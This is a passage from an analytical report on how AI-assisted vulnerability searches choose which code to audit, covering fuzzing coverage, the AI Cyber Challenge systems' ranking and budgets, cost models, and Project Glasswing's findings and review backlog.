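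Other studies have found a strong correlation between a fuzzer's coverage and the number of bugs it finds. This is a reason to cover more code, but it doesn't show that uncovered code is unusually dangerous. Even if bugs were spread evenly, a fuzzer that ran twice as much code would tend to find more of them.

The multimedia framework GStreamer had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had two harnesses and about 19% coverage, while OpenSSL had 139 harnesses. In Exiv2, a library for image metadata, researchers kept finding flaws after more than three years of continuous fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to testers focusing more on code that reads files than on code that writes them. These cases are good reasons to audit neglected code, but GitHub chose them to show how fuzzing fails, and it doesn't say how many of GStreamer's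 29 flaws were in code the fuzzers had never run.

Low coverage also makes the report less useful for choosing a target. About 81% of GStreamer's code was unreached, so even if that code contained all the project's vulnerabilities, the enrichment would be only 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2. The compression library bzip2 has 93% coverage, so its maximum enrichment is about 14. In a project like GStreamer, an agent needs another way to choose among the many unreached functions.

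A direct test would be to take the coverage reports for old releases, count how many of the vulnerabilities found later were in unreached code, and calculate the enrichment. Seidel, Schloegel and colleagues (2025) compared methods for choosing where to fuzz, using more than 1,600 crashes from OSS-Fuzz. But all of those crashes came from code that fuzzers reached, so they can't show what vulnerabilities remained in the code that fuzzers missed.

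### Bugs in code that has already run

Fuzzing can cover code without ever giving it the one value that breaks it, as with the FFmpeg slice flaw. GitHub gives the invented example of a web-server function that ran 1,910 times during fuzzing. The coverage report would show the function as fully tested, even though it never received the one number that makes it divide by zero.

The order in which code runs can matter too. If several plug-ins modify the same data, running them in a different order may cause a bug even after fuzzing has covered every branch. Some fuzzers can record which functions led to each branch, or divide a variable's possible values into ranges and try to reach each one. Tracking ranges for every variable would be impractical, so somebody has to choose the important variables. GitHub's researcher recommends those that the input controls directly and that affect critical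 operations. An agent could choose them, but it would again be deciding where to look.

Some flaws need larger inputs or longer runs than fuzzers normally allow. One flaw in the XML library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about 1 megabyte. A flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers usually stop each test in well under a second.

Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* measured how often reaching dangerous code was enough to trigger a vulnerability. In its tests of Java programs, fuzzing never reached 46% of the known vulnerabilities and reached another 39% without triggering them. It triggered the remaining 15% or so, which is roughly 28% of those it reached. If that rate held for the rest, reaching every vulnerability would trigger only about 28% of them. A larger run with more computing power reached 29 dangerous operations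 instead of 26 but triggered none of the extra three. For half of the programs, coverage reached 95% of its final level within 15 minutes.

Comparing coverage between languages can also mislead. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that fuzzing covered more of the changed code in Python projects but took longer to detect bugs there.

One alternative is to guide the fuzzer with invariants, which are conditions that should always hold, such as an index staying within its array. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a model writes the invariants and the fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to breaking one, even if they reach no new code. On two sets of known bugs, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other agent systems, including Atlantis. The method is promising for code that has already been fuzzed for years, but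 it depends on the model choosing invariants that the real flaws would break.

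## How the AI Cyber Challenge systems divided their effort

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge competed using most of the methods described so far, including reachability filters, model rankings, change scans and seed-writing agents. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the contest with its health counterpart from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final, each with a cyber reasoning system, a fully automatic system that finds and patches vulnerabilities. Nobody could help a system once the final began, so each team had to decide in advance how its system would divide its time and money.

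### What the organisers had already decided

The final lasted about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it had 48 scored projects built from 24 open-source repositories, with 63 planted vulnerabilities. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on calls to language models. Projects arrived in batches of up to eight, and a system had 12 hours for a full scan or six for a delta scan.

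The organisers chose the projects and supplied the harnesses, so the systems only had to decide where to search behind each harness. Another five projects came without harnesses and would have tested whether a system could choose its own entry points, but the organisers didn't score them. The organisers also sent out 13 static-analysis reports, each giving the location of a suspected flaw. Eight were correct, so a few of the planted flaws came with a strong hint.

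A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, earned up to 2 points, and a correct patch up to 6. Both lost value over time, down to half at the deadline. Teams could earn more by correctly matching proofs, patches and reports that concerned the same flaw. Wrong submissions reduced a project's total through a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of submissions that were correct. A system half of whose submissions were wrong lost only about 6% of its points, and its spending did not affect its score. These rules rewarded teams for trying many things quickly. A company paying to audit its own code would have more reason to choose carefully which code to audit.

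The computing budget was also large enough to fuzz every harness. Counting a repository's harnesses once for each project built from it gives about 780 combinations of project and harness. Running each combination on 16 processor cores for six hours would take about 75,000 core-hours. The winning team planned to use about 18,000 core-hours on each project, or more than 860,000 over 48 projects. Plain fuzzing of every harness would have used less than a tenth of that total, although repeating it with several sanitizers would have taken more. Model credits were scarcer, since $50,000 divided among 780 combinations is about $64 each.

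### Where the model calls went

Zhang and colleagues had at least two security experts review the code of each system. The table is based mainly on their findings, with details from the teams' own accounts:

| System and final place | What models did in the search for bugs | How the system chose where to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (1st) | Suggested flaws, wrote inputs and input generators | Budget shares for each project, module and harness, then reachability and a model's own choice |
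| Buttercup (2nd) | Wrote seed inputs and proofs | No separate list of candidates; the agent judged the code while writing proofs |
| RoboDuck (3rd) | Suggested flaws, reviewed them and wrote proofs | Scored every report and reviewed the highest-scoring ones |
| FuzzingBrain (4th) | Ranked functions and wrote proofs | One worker for each harness and sanitizer, then a ranking of reachable functions |
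| Artiphishell (5th) | Described input formats, suggested flaws, wrote seed inputs and proofs | Weighted votes from several tools and models |
| BugBuster (6th) | Wrote and selected seed inputs | Models didn't choose code; fuzzers did the searching |
| Lacrosse (7th) | Wrote seed inputs and suggested flaws | A central scheduler set priorities, and several models voted on candidates |

The teams' published rules rank harnesses, functions or suspected flaws, rather than whole files as Anthropic does.

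*ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report, gives the most detailed rules for dividing a budget. Atlantis runs a manager program for each project, which calculates the project's share from the money left and the number of projects still to come. After a small reserve for checking static-analysis reports, 25% of the model budget goes to patching and 37.5% to each of two bug finders. One works on both languages in the contest, and the other specialises in either C or Java. Delta scans were to get twice as many processor cores as full scans for half as long, so both would use the same number of core-hours. The manager also accounts for the number of harnesses and passes unspent money to later projects.

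None of these rules estimates how likely a project is to contain a vulnerability. That was reasonable in a contest where most projects had a planted one, but it would waste effort across Gross's 2,700 repositories.

Each bug finder also prioritizes its own targets. The C finder reprioritizes its harnesses as it runs, based on static-analysis reports, public records of past vulnerabilities, reachability, crashes and whether the fuzzers are working properly. The Java finder concentrates on calls to security-critical functions, such as those that build database queries, because most Java vulnerabilities involve such a call.

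Team Atlanta kept the three finders largely separate so that a failure in one wouldn't stop the others. This also spared the team from predicting which method would work best on each project, though it had to pay for several. On C projects, the general finder produced 76 accepted proofs and the C specialist 18, even though their planned budgets were equal. On Java projects, the Java specialist produced 15 and the general finder 8. These counts come from incomplete logs. Another 68 of the C specialist's proofs were duplicates, so the general finder may have found the same flaws sooner rather than chosen better places to look.

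Buttercup's agent decides what looks vulnerable while it tries to write an input that triggers the flaw. Most other systems that used models to write such inputs first made a list of suspected flaws. Working without a list avoids sorting through thousands of suspicions, but it makes Buttercup's choices harder to evaluate because there is no ranking to compare with the flaws that turned out to be real. Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup, also avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones would be good enough if people divided the work into clear tasks.

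Sheng and colleagues describe **FuzzingBrain**'s 23 strategies, each of which is a separate program that calls language models. Ten look for flaws and 13 write patches. Of the ten, six are for full scans, two are for delta scans, one is for following up static-analysis reports, and one is for projects without harnesses. A strategy tries several models in a fixed order, giving each up to five attempts, and normally stops after 30 minutes.

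In a full scan, models rank the functions that a harness can reach. Sheng and colleagues give the exact rule for a related task, patching a flaw that the system hasn't proved. A model scores each reachable function from 1 to 10, where 10 means a definite error and 7 to 9 means strong signs of one. The system discards everything below 7 and by default sends the top five functions to the patching model, so a vulnerable function ranked sixth gets no further attention. If a harness reaches 1,000 functions, the system keeps at most 0.5% of them.

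lkmidas, in *Two-year Recap*, writes that only the top five candidates went on to further analysis in the search for bugs too. But lkmidas belonged to the BugBuster team and was working from a podcast interview, and warns that these notes on rival systems may contain mistakes.

One of FuzzingBrain's scoring guides for Java looks for malicious code, such as backdoors. This suited the contest because some of the planted flaws were backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag". The guide would probably be much less useful for finding ordinary programming mistakes.

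The team also had to ration work among harnesses because a project could produce more than 50 combinations of harness and sanitizer. After the practice round in which it ran out of OpenAI credits, it limited each worker's model-based search to 60 minutes, or 45 if another worker had already proved a flaw in the same project. It also stopped using UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects errors such as integer overflow, and used MemorySanitizer only on projects with ten or fewer harnesses.

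The time limits probably caused the system to miss few bugs, because it made most of its discoveries in practice rounds within the first half hour. Dropping UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer was riskier. That sanitizer was needed to detect one planted flaw, an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, and four of the real bugs that teams found in the final. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system would miss such flaws.

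Artiphishell collects candidates from language models, two static-analysis tools and a measure of the code's entropy (roughly, how irregular it is), then ranks them by weighted vote. For example, with invented weights of 3 for a model and 1 for each static-analysis tool, a function flagged by the model and one tool would score 4 and rank above a function flagged only by the two tools, which would score 2. Voting works well if the sources make different mistakes, but if they all flag the same harmless parser, it moves further up the list.

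Before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* compared the seven approaches using the same podcast interviews. It reports that a large part of Artiphishell's model budget went to Grammar Guy, a component that writes descriptions of a program's input format and improves them based on which code remains unreached. This spending on reaching code left less of the budget for judging it.

Lacrosse also uses weighted votes, but only among models, and sends the winning candidates for patching without first trying to prove them. A central scheduler assigns work to between 300 and 500 fuzzing agents according to its priorities. The whole system therefore depended on one machine, which ran out of memory early in the final.

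**BugBuster.** The BugBuster team chose simple, familiar methods. Language models write programs that generate seed inputs, and for a new project a model also decides which types of stored file would make useful seeds. Models also write patches and check static-analysis reports, but they never pick functions to examine. In delta scans, a special group of fuzzers steers towards the changed functions, but Zhang and colleagues found that such steering led to no discoveries in these scans that other systems missed.

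### RoboDuck's funnel

RoboDuck has the clearest published system for choosing which suspicions to pursue. It casts a very wide net, then spends more on each report as fewer remain. For a full scan, it works as follows:

1. Infer, a static-analysis tool, reports operations in C code that it can't prove safe. Two language models also look for flaws, in single functions and in groups of related files.
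2. A model rates each report as "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. RoboDuck ignores the word itself and reads the probability that the model assigned to it, which gives a score between 0 and 1. It averages several attempts because the probabilities vary.
3. An agent with tools for browsing the code reviews the highest-scoring reports. It rejects those it considers false and adds details to the rest.
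4. Three models try in parallel to write an input that triggers each surviving flaw, while another agent starts on a patch.

Probabilities help keep the scores from bunching together. Two reports can both be "likely" but have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.62, so RoboDuck can still rank them.

Theori estimates that scoring costs about $0.001 per report and agent review about $0.50. The agent reviews the highest-scoring 20% of reports, or fewer if the project reaches its spending limit. At these rates, scoring 20,000 reports and reviewing 4,000 of them would cost about $2,020, compared with about $10,000 to review them all.

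Whether this is a good bargain depends on how many real flaws make the top 20%. Theori says about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms in its setup. If the same were true of all 20,000 reports, 20 would be real. The table shows what different levels of ranking recall would mean:

| Method | Cost | Real flaws reviewed | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $10,000 | 20 | $500 |
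| Review a random 20% | $2,000 | 4 | $500 |
| Score first, with 50% recall | $2,020 | 10 | $202 |
| Score first, with 90% recall | $2,020 | 18 | $112 |

Even a mediocre scorer greatly reduces the cost of each discovery, because scoring a report costs far less than reviewing it. But it would also discard half of the real flaws before an agent saw them. Theori doesn't report the scorer's recall, so there is no way to tell which row is closest to the truth.

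According to lkmidas's notes on Theori's interview, about half of the reports that passed agent review were still false alarms. That is far better than one real report in a thousand, but like Anthropic's confirmation rate, it measures precision, not how many real flaws the earlier steps discarded.

The spending limit may have mattered more than the 20% rule. Each team's model credits came to about $940 per project, including the five unscored ones, so spending $2,020 on one project would have used up more than two projects' shares. With a limit of $500, for example, RoboDuck could score all 20,000 reports but review only the top 960, or 4.8%. The team spent $11,500 on models in the final, enough for 23,000 reviews if it had bought nothing else.

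Theori has released RoboDuck's code, so researchers could measure how much of its success comes from ranking reports and how much from the agents that review them and write proofs. They could run the system on the contest's projects twice with the same spending limit, once with its normal scores and once with the reports in random order, and compare how many flaws it proves.

### What the teams spent and found

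The table gives each system's accepted proofs, with duplicates removed, and its spending:

| System | Flaws proved | Spent on models | Spent on computing | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 43 | $29,400 | $73,900 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | 28 | $21,100 | $18,500 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 34 | $11,500 | $20,300 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | $12,200 | $63,200 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | 28 | $2,900 | $54,900 | 135.9 |
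| BugBuster | 41 | $1,100 | $38,700 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | $600 | $7,100 | 9.6 |

These counts seem to include real bugs as well as planted ones. FuzzingBrain's 28, for instance, include six zero-days. Dividing the counts by the number of planted flaws would therefore make the systems look better than they were. *ATLANTIS* makes this calculation, but uses an early official total of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

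Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Since Atlantis proved at most 43 planted flaws, other systems must have found at least 11 that it missed. This is a good reason to combine different methods, as Team Atlanta did within its own system.

DARPA also reports an average cost of about $152 per competition task. The spending in the table adds up to about $355,000, or roughly $1,000 per team per project. DARPA may be counting several tasks per project, but it doesn't define a task in its announcement, so the $152 figure is a poor guide to the cost of an audit.

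Trail of Bits (2025) compares the teams by cost per point. Theori spent $151 per point, Trail of Bits $181 and Team Atlanta $263. This is a fair measure of value in the contest but a poor measure of how well the teams searched for vulnerabilities, because most points came from patches and from matching patches to proofs of vulnerability. Only about a fifth of the points won by Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, came from the proofs themselves.

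Counts of the real bugs also differ. DARPA had confirmed 18 at the time of its August 2025 announcement, six in C projects and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct crashes, ten in C and 15 in Java. Neither source explains the difference. They may have grouped related crashes differently, though this is only a guess. The later list has three separate crashes in curl and three integer overflows in the proxy program shadowsocks. Counting each of these groups as one bug would reduce the C total from ten to six, which matches DARPA's figure. Several of the Java bugs are stack overflows in the same PDF library, so similar grouping could also explain the difference in the Java counts.

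Several people who wrote the later study had competed on Team Atlanta or the FuzzingBrain team, and its fuzzing experiment used a component of Atlantis. This is a conflict of interest, although all seven teams had a chance to check the parts about them, and people from one of the organising companies also helped write the study. Its main conclusion also isn't especially flattering to the winner, since it attributes most of the difference in scores to reliability.

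### Do the results show good selection?

The competing systems mostly did not choose which code to audit, because the contest gave them little need to choose well. In a later test by Zhang and colleagues, plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. That test used only the harnesses that could reach a flaw. A competing system would not have known which harnesses those were, but it had enough computing power that it could have run all of them.

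BugBuster best shows how far a team could get without models choosing code. It proved 41 flaws, only two fewer than Atlantis, and spent less than a twentieth as much on models. It came sixth mainly because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software. But its success may not carry over to software that people have already fuzzed for years. BugBuster earned 49 of its 70 proof points on C projects, where many of the planted flaws were deliberately made easy for fuzzers to find.

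Crashes also strongly affected the final ranking. Buttercup stopped scoring after the third of the contest's seven phases and RoboDuck after the fourth. The likely cause was Wireshark, whose 47 compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it stopped. FuzzingBrain's makers say it submitted nothing after the fourth day, and they lost the logs that might have explained why. Atlantis worked in every phase but failed on all the projects from the Java library POI. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

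Some systems found flaws and then discarded them. One flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux distributions, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once rejected valid proofs of it. The five planted flaws in shadowsocks were on different lines of the same function, and some systems treated them as duplicates. A list of missed flaws therefore can't show which code a system failed to examine.

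No team spent all its model credits, and together the teams used less than a quarter of the $350,000 available. There is little evidence that they saved money by finding the right code quickly. Team Atlanta designed Atlantis to use its whole budget but still left 41% of its credits unspent. Artiphishell had a mistake in its budget settings, and other systems stopped working. A system that was still running could often have used its leftover credits to review more code instead of relying on its ranking.

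Teams that spent more on models generally ranked higher, which Trail of Bits takes as a sign that the money was well spent. Running time could also explain this pattern, since a system that keeps running has more time to spend money and score points. Much of the model spending also went on patches, which were worth three times as many points as proofs.

The Java projects offer a fairer comparison. Twenty-two of the 23 planted Java flaws appeared in the first two phases, before Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped scoring. Java was also harder for ordinary fuzzers. These are the points each system earned for Java proofs:

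| System | Points for Java proofs |
|---|---|
| RoboDuck | 31.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | 29.7 |
| Atlantis | 27.0 |
| Buttercup | 21.3 |
| BugBuster | 21.1 |
| Artiphishell | 16.5 |
| Lacrosse | 0 |

The two leaders relied most heavily on language models, and both used them to rank what to examine. Buttercup also had models write proofs but didn't rank candidates first, and it did no better than BugBuster. This is probably the best evidence from the contest that ranking helps, but it is weak because the systems differed in many other ways. For example, RoboDuck used more powerful models than Buttercup, and Atlantis might have led if it hadn't failed on POI, which contained seven of the Java flaws. The leaders' advantage may also have come from writing the well-formed documents and archives that these flaws required, rather than from finding the vulnerable code.

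## Auditing everything or auditing a ranked selection: cost and yield

The teams in the AI Cyber Challenge left most of their model credits unspent, so they lost little by examining too much code. An auditor with a tighter budget has to decide whether to examine every function or rank them first and examine only the most promising.

### When ranking pays

Suppose it costs c to audit a function and r to rank one, and the auditor keeps a fraction f of the functions. The kept functions include a fraction R of the vulnerable ones, which is the ranking recall. Ranking changes the average cost per function from c to r + fc, and the audit finds R times as many bugs as a full audit would. The cost per bug therefore falls if:

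(r + fc) / R < c

Dividing by c and rearranging gives:

r/c + f < R

The number of bugs in the program and the agent's skill at detecting them both cancel out, so an auditor can use this condition without knowing either.

Take a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and an agent that detects half of the bugs in the code it audits. Auditing costs $0.50 per function and ranking costs $0.001. The ranker keeps 10% of the functions and 70% of the vulnerable ones. (All these numbers are invented.) The left side of the condition is 0.102, far below 0.7, so ranking pays:

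| Audit | Cost | Bugs found | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every function | $5,000 | 5 | $1,000 |
| Top 10% | $510 | 3.5 | $146 |
| The other 90%, audited afterwards | $4,500 | 1.5 | $3,000 |

The last row shows the cost of finding the bugs that the ranked audit misses. Spending $3,000 would be well worth it to find a flaw that lets strangers take over a server, but not to find a crash in a tool that few people use.

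Ranking usually costs almost nothing compared with auditing, so it lowers the cost per bug whenever the share of bugs kept (R) is greater than the share of code kept (f), which means an enrichment above 1. This condition is very easy to meet. Kawakoya and colleagues' rules, which kept 63% of the repaired functions in 22% of the code, would cut the cost per bug by about two thirds. But a ranker that kept 10% of the functions and 15% of the bugs would also meet the condition, while missing 85% of the bugs. A low cost per bug is therefore a poor goal for anyone who has to defend the whole program.

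The money that ranking saves can also pay for more passes over the selected code. If each pass found half of the bugs remaining in the code it covered, four passes over the top 10% would cost $2,010 and find about 6.6 bugs, while a single pass over all the code would cost $5,000 and find fewer. In practice, repeated passes would find less than this estimate because a model that misunderstands a function once will often misunderstand it again. They would also miss the three bugs in the code that the ranker excluded.

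The calculation assumes every function costs the same to audit, but rankers tend to favour long, complicated functions, so the top 10% might account for 20% or 30% of the cost of a full audit. It also assumes that the agent detects bugs equally well in high-ranked and low-ranked code, that all bugs matter equally, and, least realistically, that checking the agent's reports is free.

OpenAnt's call-graph filter uses no model and kept 3.6% of the functions. To lower the cost per bug, it only had to keep more than 3.6% of the vulnerabilities that the later stages could detect, and it very probably did.

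The costs Korda and Evron report also varied enormously between projects. Each flaw OpenAnt reproduced cost about $3.60 in Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, $8 in n8n and $443 in OpenSSL. Someone who only wanted to find many flaws would gain more from choosing the right project than from choosing the right functions. But a flaw in OpenSSL could affect far more people, and OpenAnt assumes an attacker with only a browser, which suits web applications better than it suits OpenSSL.

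### Antaeus with and without its ranking

To learn what ranking contributes, researchers have to run the same model on the same code with and without it. Armillotta and colleagues did this with 35 C and C++ repositories, each containing a known logic flaw, either improper access control or exposure of sensitive information. An auditor wouldn't know which type to expect, so Antaeus searched each repository once for each type.

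Its ranking has three steps:

1. A loose keyword search removes code that seems unrelated to permissions, configuration changes or other sensitive operations.
2. Antaeus reduces each remaining function to its signature (its name, inputs and type of result) and the names of the functions it calls. This lets a model consider far more functions than if it had to read all their code.
3. An agent reads these short descriptions in chunks and ranks the functions by how relevant they are to the class of flaw.

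Across the two searches, the keyword step left files containing 186,859 functions, and the agent selected 6,112 of them, about a 31-fold reduction. The reduction relative to the whole repositories was larger, because the keyword step had already removed 88% of the files in one search and 77% in the other. The selected functions included all 35 known vulnerable ones, a ranking recall of 100%.

Keeping all 35 flaws is an excellent result, but it is consistent with a true recall as low as about 90%. Memorization may also explain some of it, because 28 of the flaws were public before the models' training data ended. The ranking agent also kept the seven that became public later, but a sample that small is consistent with a true recall of only 60%.

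The researchers then compared Antaeus with simpler methods, running each three times. Isolated checks gave the model the same selected functions as Antaeus, but one at a time and with no context from the repository. Other runs let agents explore the repositories freely, with or without Antaeus's ranking.

| Method | Model | Found in at least one of three runs | Average found per run | False alarms per run |
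|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus | Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
| Isolated function checks | Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
| Free-roaming agent | Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Same agent with the ranking | Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Free-roaming agent | Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |
| Same agent with the ranking | Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |
| Antaeus | GPT-5.4 | 14 | 12.7 | 3,606 |
| Isolated function checks | GPT-5.4 | 8 | 6.3 | 5,516 |

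GPT-5.4 found none of the flaws as a free-roaming agent, with or without the ranking. Antaeus also found 20 when it used Opus 4.8.

The ranking nearly tripled the number of flaws the agent found in an average run with Opus 4.7, but made no clear difference with Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 total over three runs rose from seven flaws to nine, but only because the flaws varied more from run to run. In an average run, the agent found slightly fewer flaws and raised two and a half times as many false alarms. Opus 4.8 may have been better at choosing code for itself, or it may have stopped partway down the list, as agents given a ranking tend to do.

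The result for the Opus 4.7 agent without the ranking may be too low. It had at least one run with no false alarms in each of the 28 older repositories but in none of the seven newer ones, so one whole run on the older repositories may have failed. If so, the agent found about 3.2 flaws per run, which is still only half of what it found with the ranking.

The earlier experiment without the repository summary suggests that Antaeus did better than the isolated checks because of the added context. Ranking doesn't explain the difference, since both examined the same functions, but it made the added context affordable. Antaeus cost about $530 for all 35 repositories, and the same analysis of all 186,859 functions would have cost around $16,000.

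The free-roaming Opus 4.7 agent cost about $290 without the ranking, and the isolated checks cost about $40. Armillotta and colleagues put the cost per flaw at $27 for Antaeus, $58 for the agent and $4 for the isolated checks. The isolated checks were the cheapest, but they missed 26 of the 35 flaws.

These costs exclude the time people spend checking the reports. Forescout's validation, mentioned earlier, took about 13 minutes per finding. At that rate, checking the reports from one Antaeus run would take nearly 390 hours, or about 22 hours for each real flaw. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $39,000, more than 70 times as much as running the models. The unranked Opus 4.8 agent, which chose its own targets, would need about 54 hours of checking, or 13 to 14 hours per real flaw, but it found less than a quarter as many flaws as Antaeus.

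Some of the false alarms may be real flaws that nobody has confirmed, because the researchers counted only the one known flaw in each repository. The test also covers only two classes of flaw. Function names and calls probably reveal more about who may change a setting than about whether a loop runs past the end of a buffer, so the same ranking method might work less well for memory errors. Each new class would also need another search, with its own ranking and false alarms. However, Antaeus with Opus 4.7 found 57% of the older flaws and 57% of the newer ones, so there is no sign that it relied on remembering them.

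### What large campaigns spend and find

Companies have run much larger searches on software where nobody knew what there was to find. Carlini and colleagues' searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg used the file ratings from 1 to 5 to decide where agents started, while their test on OSS-Fuzz projects gave each agent an entry point:

| Search with Mythos Preview | Runs | Cost | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
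| OpenBSD | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash machines, and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg | Several hundred | About $10,000 | The H.264 slice flaw and several other important vulnerabilities |
| OSS-Fuzz projects | About 7,000, one per entry point | Not published | 595 milder crashes, a handful of more serious ones, and 10 complete takeovers of a program's control flow |

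If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the OpenBSD search cost at most about $330 to $560 per finding. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many findings were serious, or how quickly the yield fell as agents moved down the list of files, so these costs don't show whether the ratings saved money.

The OSS-Fuzz test comes closer to exhaustive auditing because it covered every entry point, although a single run on each is shallow. About one run in 12 produced one of the milder crashes, and one in 700 produced a complete takeover.

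Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, used Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company first asked an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The agent produced findings but covered little of the code. Cloudflare estimates that in a repository of 100,000 lines, one session can usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of the attack surface before the model's context window fills up.

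Full coverage of a modest-sized repository at that depth would take about 1,000 sessions if none of them overlapped. At the OpenBSD price of $20 a run, that would cost $20,000, and covering a repository as large as Wireshark would cost about $1 million. This rough estimate suggests that one agent run on a large codebase covers only a small sample of it, even if nobody meant to select anything.

Cloudflare's scaffold now divides the work into narrow tasks. One agent maps the repository, including its entry points and trust boundaries, and writes the tasks, each of which pairs a type of attack with an area of code. About 50 agents work on these at once, and each can start a few helpers. The agents flag areas they looked at but didn't cover well, and the scaffold puts those areas back in the queue. Cloudflare added this step because the model tended to drift towards types of attack that had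 already worked. A ranking that learned only from earlier successes could develop the same bias.

Other agents then try to disprove each finding and merge duplicates. For flaws in shared libraries, they also check whether an attacker can reach the flaw from outside, which Cloudflare considers the most important check. Cloudflare tunes its scaffold to report too much rather than too little, and accepts the extra checking.

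Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs by May 2026, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare's staff considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Neither Cloudflare nor Anthropic gives that rate, the number of tasks or the cost, so Cloudflare's experience is better evidence about how to organise a search than about whether narrow tasks find more bugs per dollar.

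In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which repeatedly scans open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. Maintainers can guide the scans by specifying what to test and which inputs to distrust. The service doesn't rank files, but it still has to choose between projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that how often a project is scanned will depend on demand and on how widely the project is used.

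Penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. That is very high precision, but the sample covered only 48 projects and only findings the scanner had rated as serious.

### The cost of checking

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic gives partners such as Cloudflare access to Mythos Preview and also searches open-source projects itself. It committed $100 million in model credits, enough for five million runs at the OpenBSD price of $20 each. With that much computing available, people's time became the main limit.

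Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source searches. These are the first and latest published figures:

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
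| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day between these dates, but the number waiting for review grew by more than 10,000. At that pace, they would need nearly three years to review the rest, even if Claude found nothing more. This estimate excludes the reports that went straight to maintainers.

Passing review also doesn't guarantee that a finding is reported. The firms had judged 6,009 findings real by November, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers came through them. Some of the remaining findings duplicated known bugs, and Anthropic says it has held back many confirmed ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

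Patches have caught up somewhat, from one for every 237 candidates in May to one for every 60 in November. Critics count far fewer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217 and says that only 15 of them came after early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied. The larger number is the better measure of what the searches achieved. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI search of open-source projects.)

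VulnCheck's stronger point is that a backlog loses value over time, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report it first. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Some of that increase may be bookkeeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

The 94% figure also covers only about a sixth of the candidates, which were chosen mainly for their severity. It counts duplicates as real, along with bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix because attackers can't normally reach them. Anthropic itself recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

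Choosing the most severe candidates first works only if the model judges severity well. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical. Help Net Security reports that among 27 findings with public CVE entries, the model had rated eight critical, and only one of those ratings held up. To exploit one of the overrated bugs, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential. A queue sorted by the model's ratings will therefore put some minor bugs ahead of serious ones.

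OSS Scanner avoids Anthropic's bottleneck by sending reports straight to maintainers, who then have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of those 34, he and his colleagues decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine.

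That seems inconsistent with one invalid finding in 97. The testers and the curl developers may have applied different standards, since a report can describe a real bug that does no harm in the way people use curl. Curl has also had far more security review than most projects, so it may have had few serious bugs left to find.

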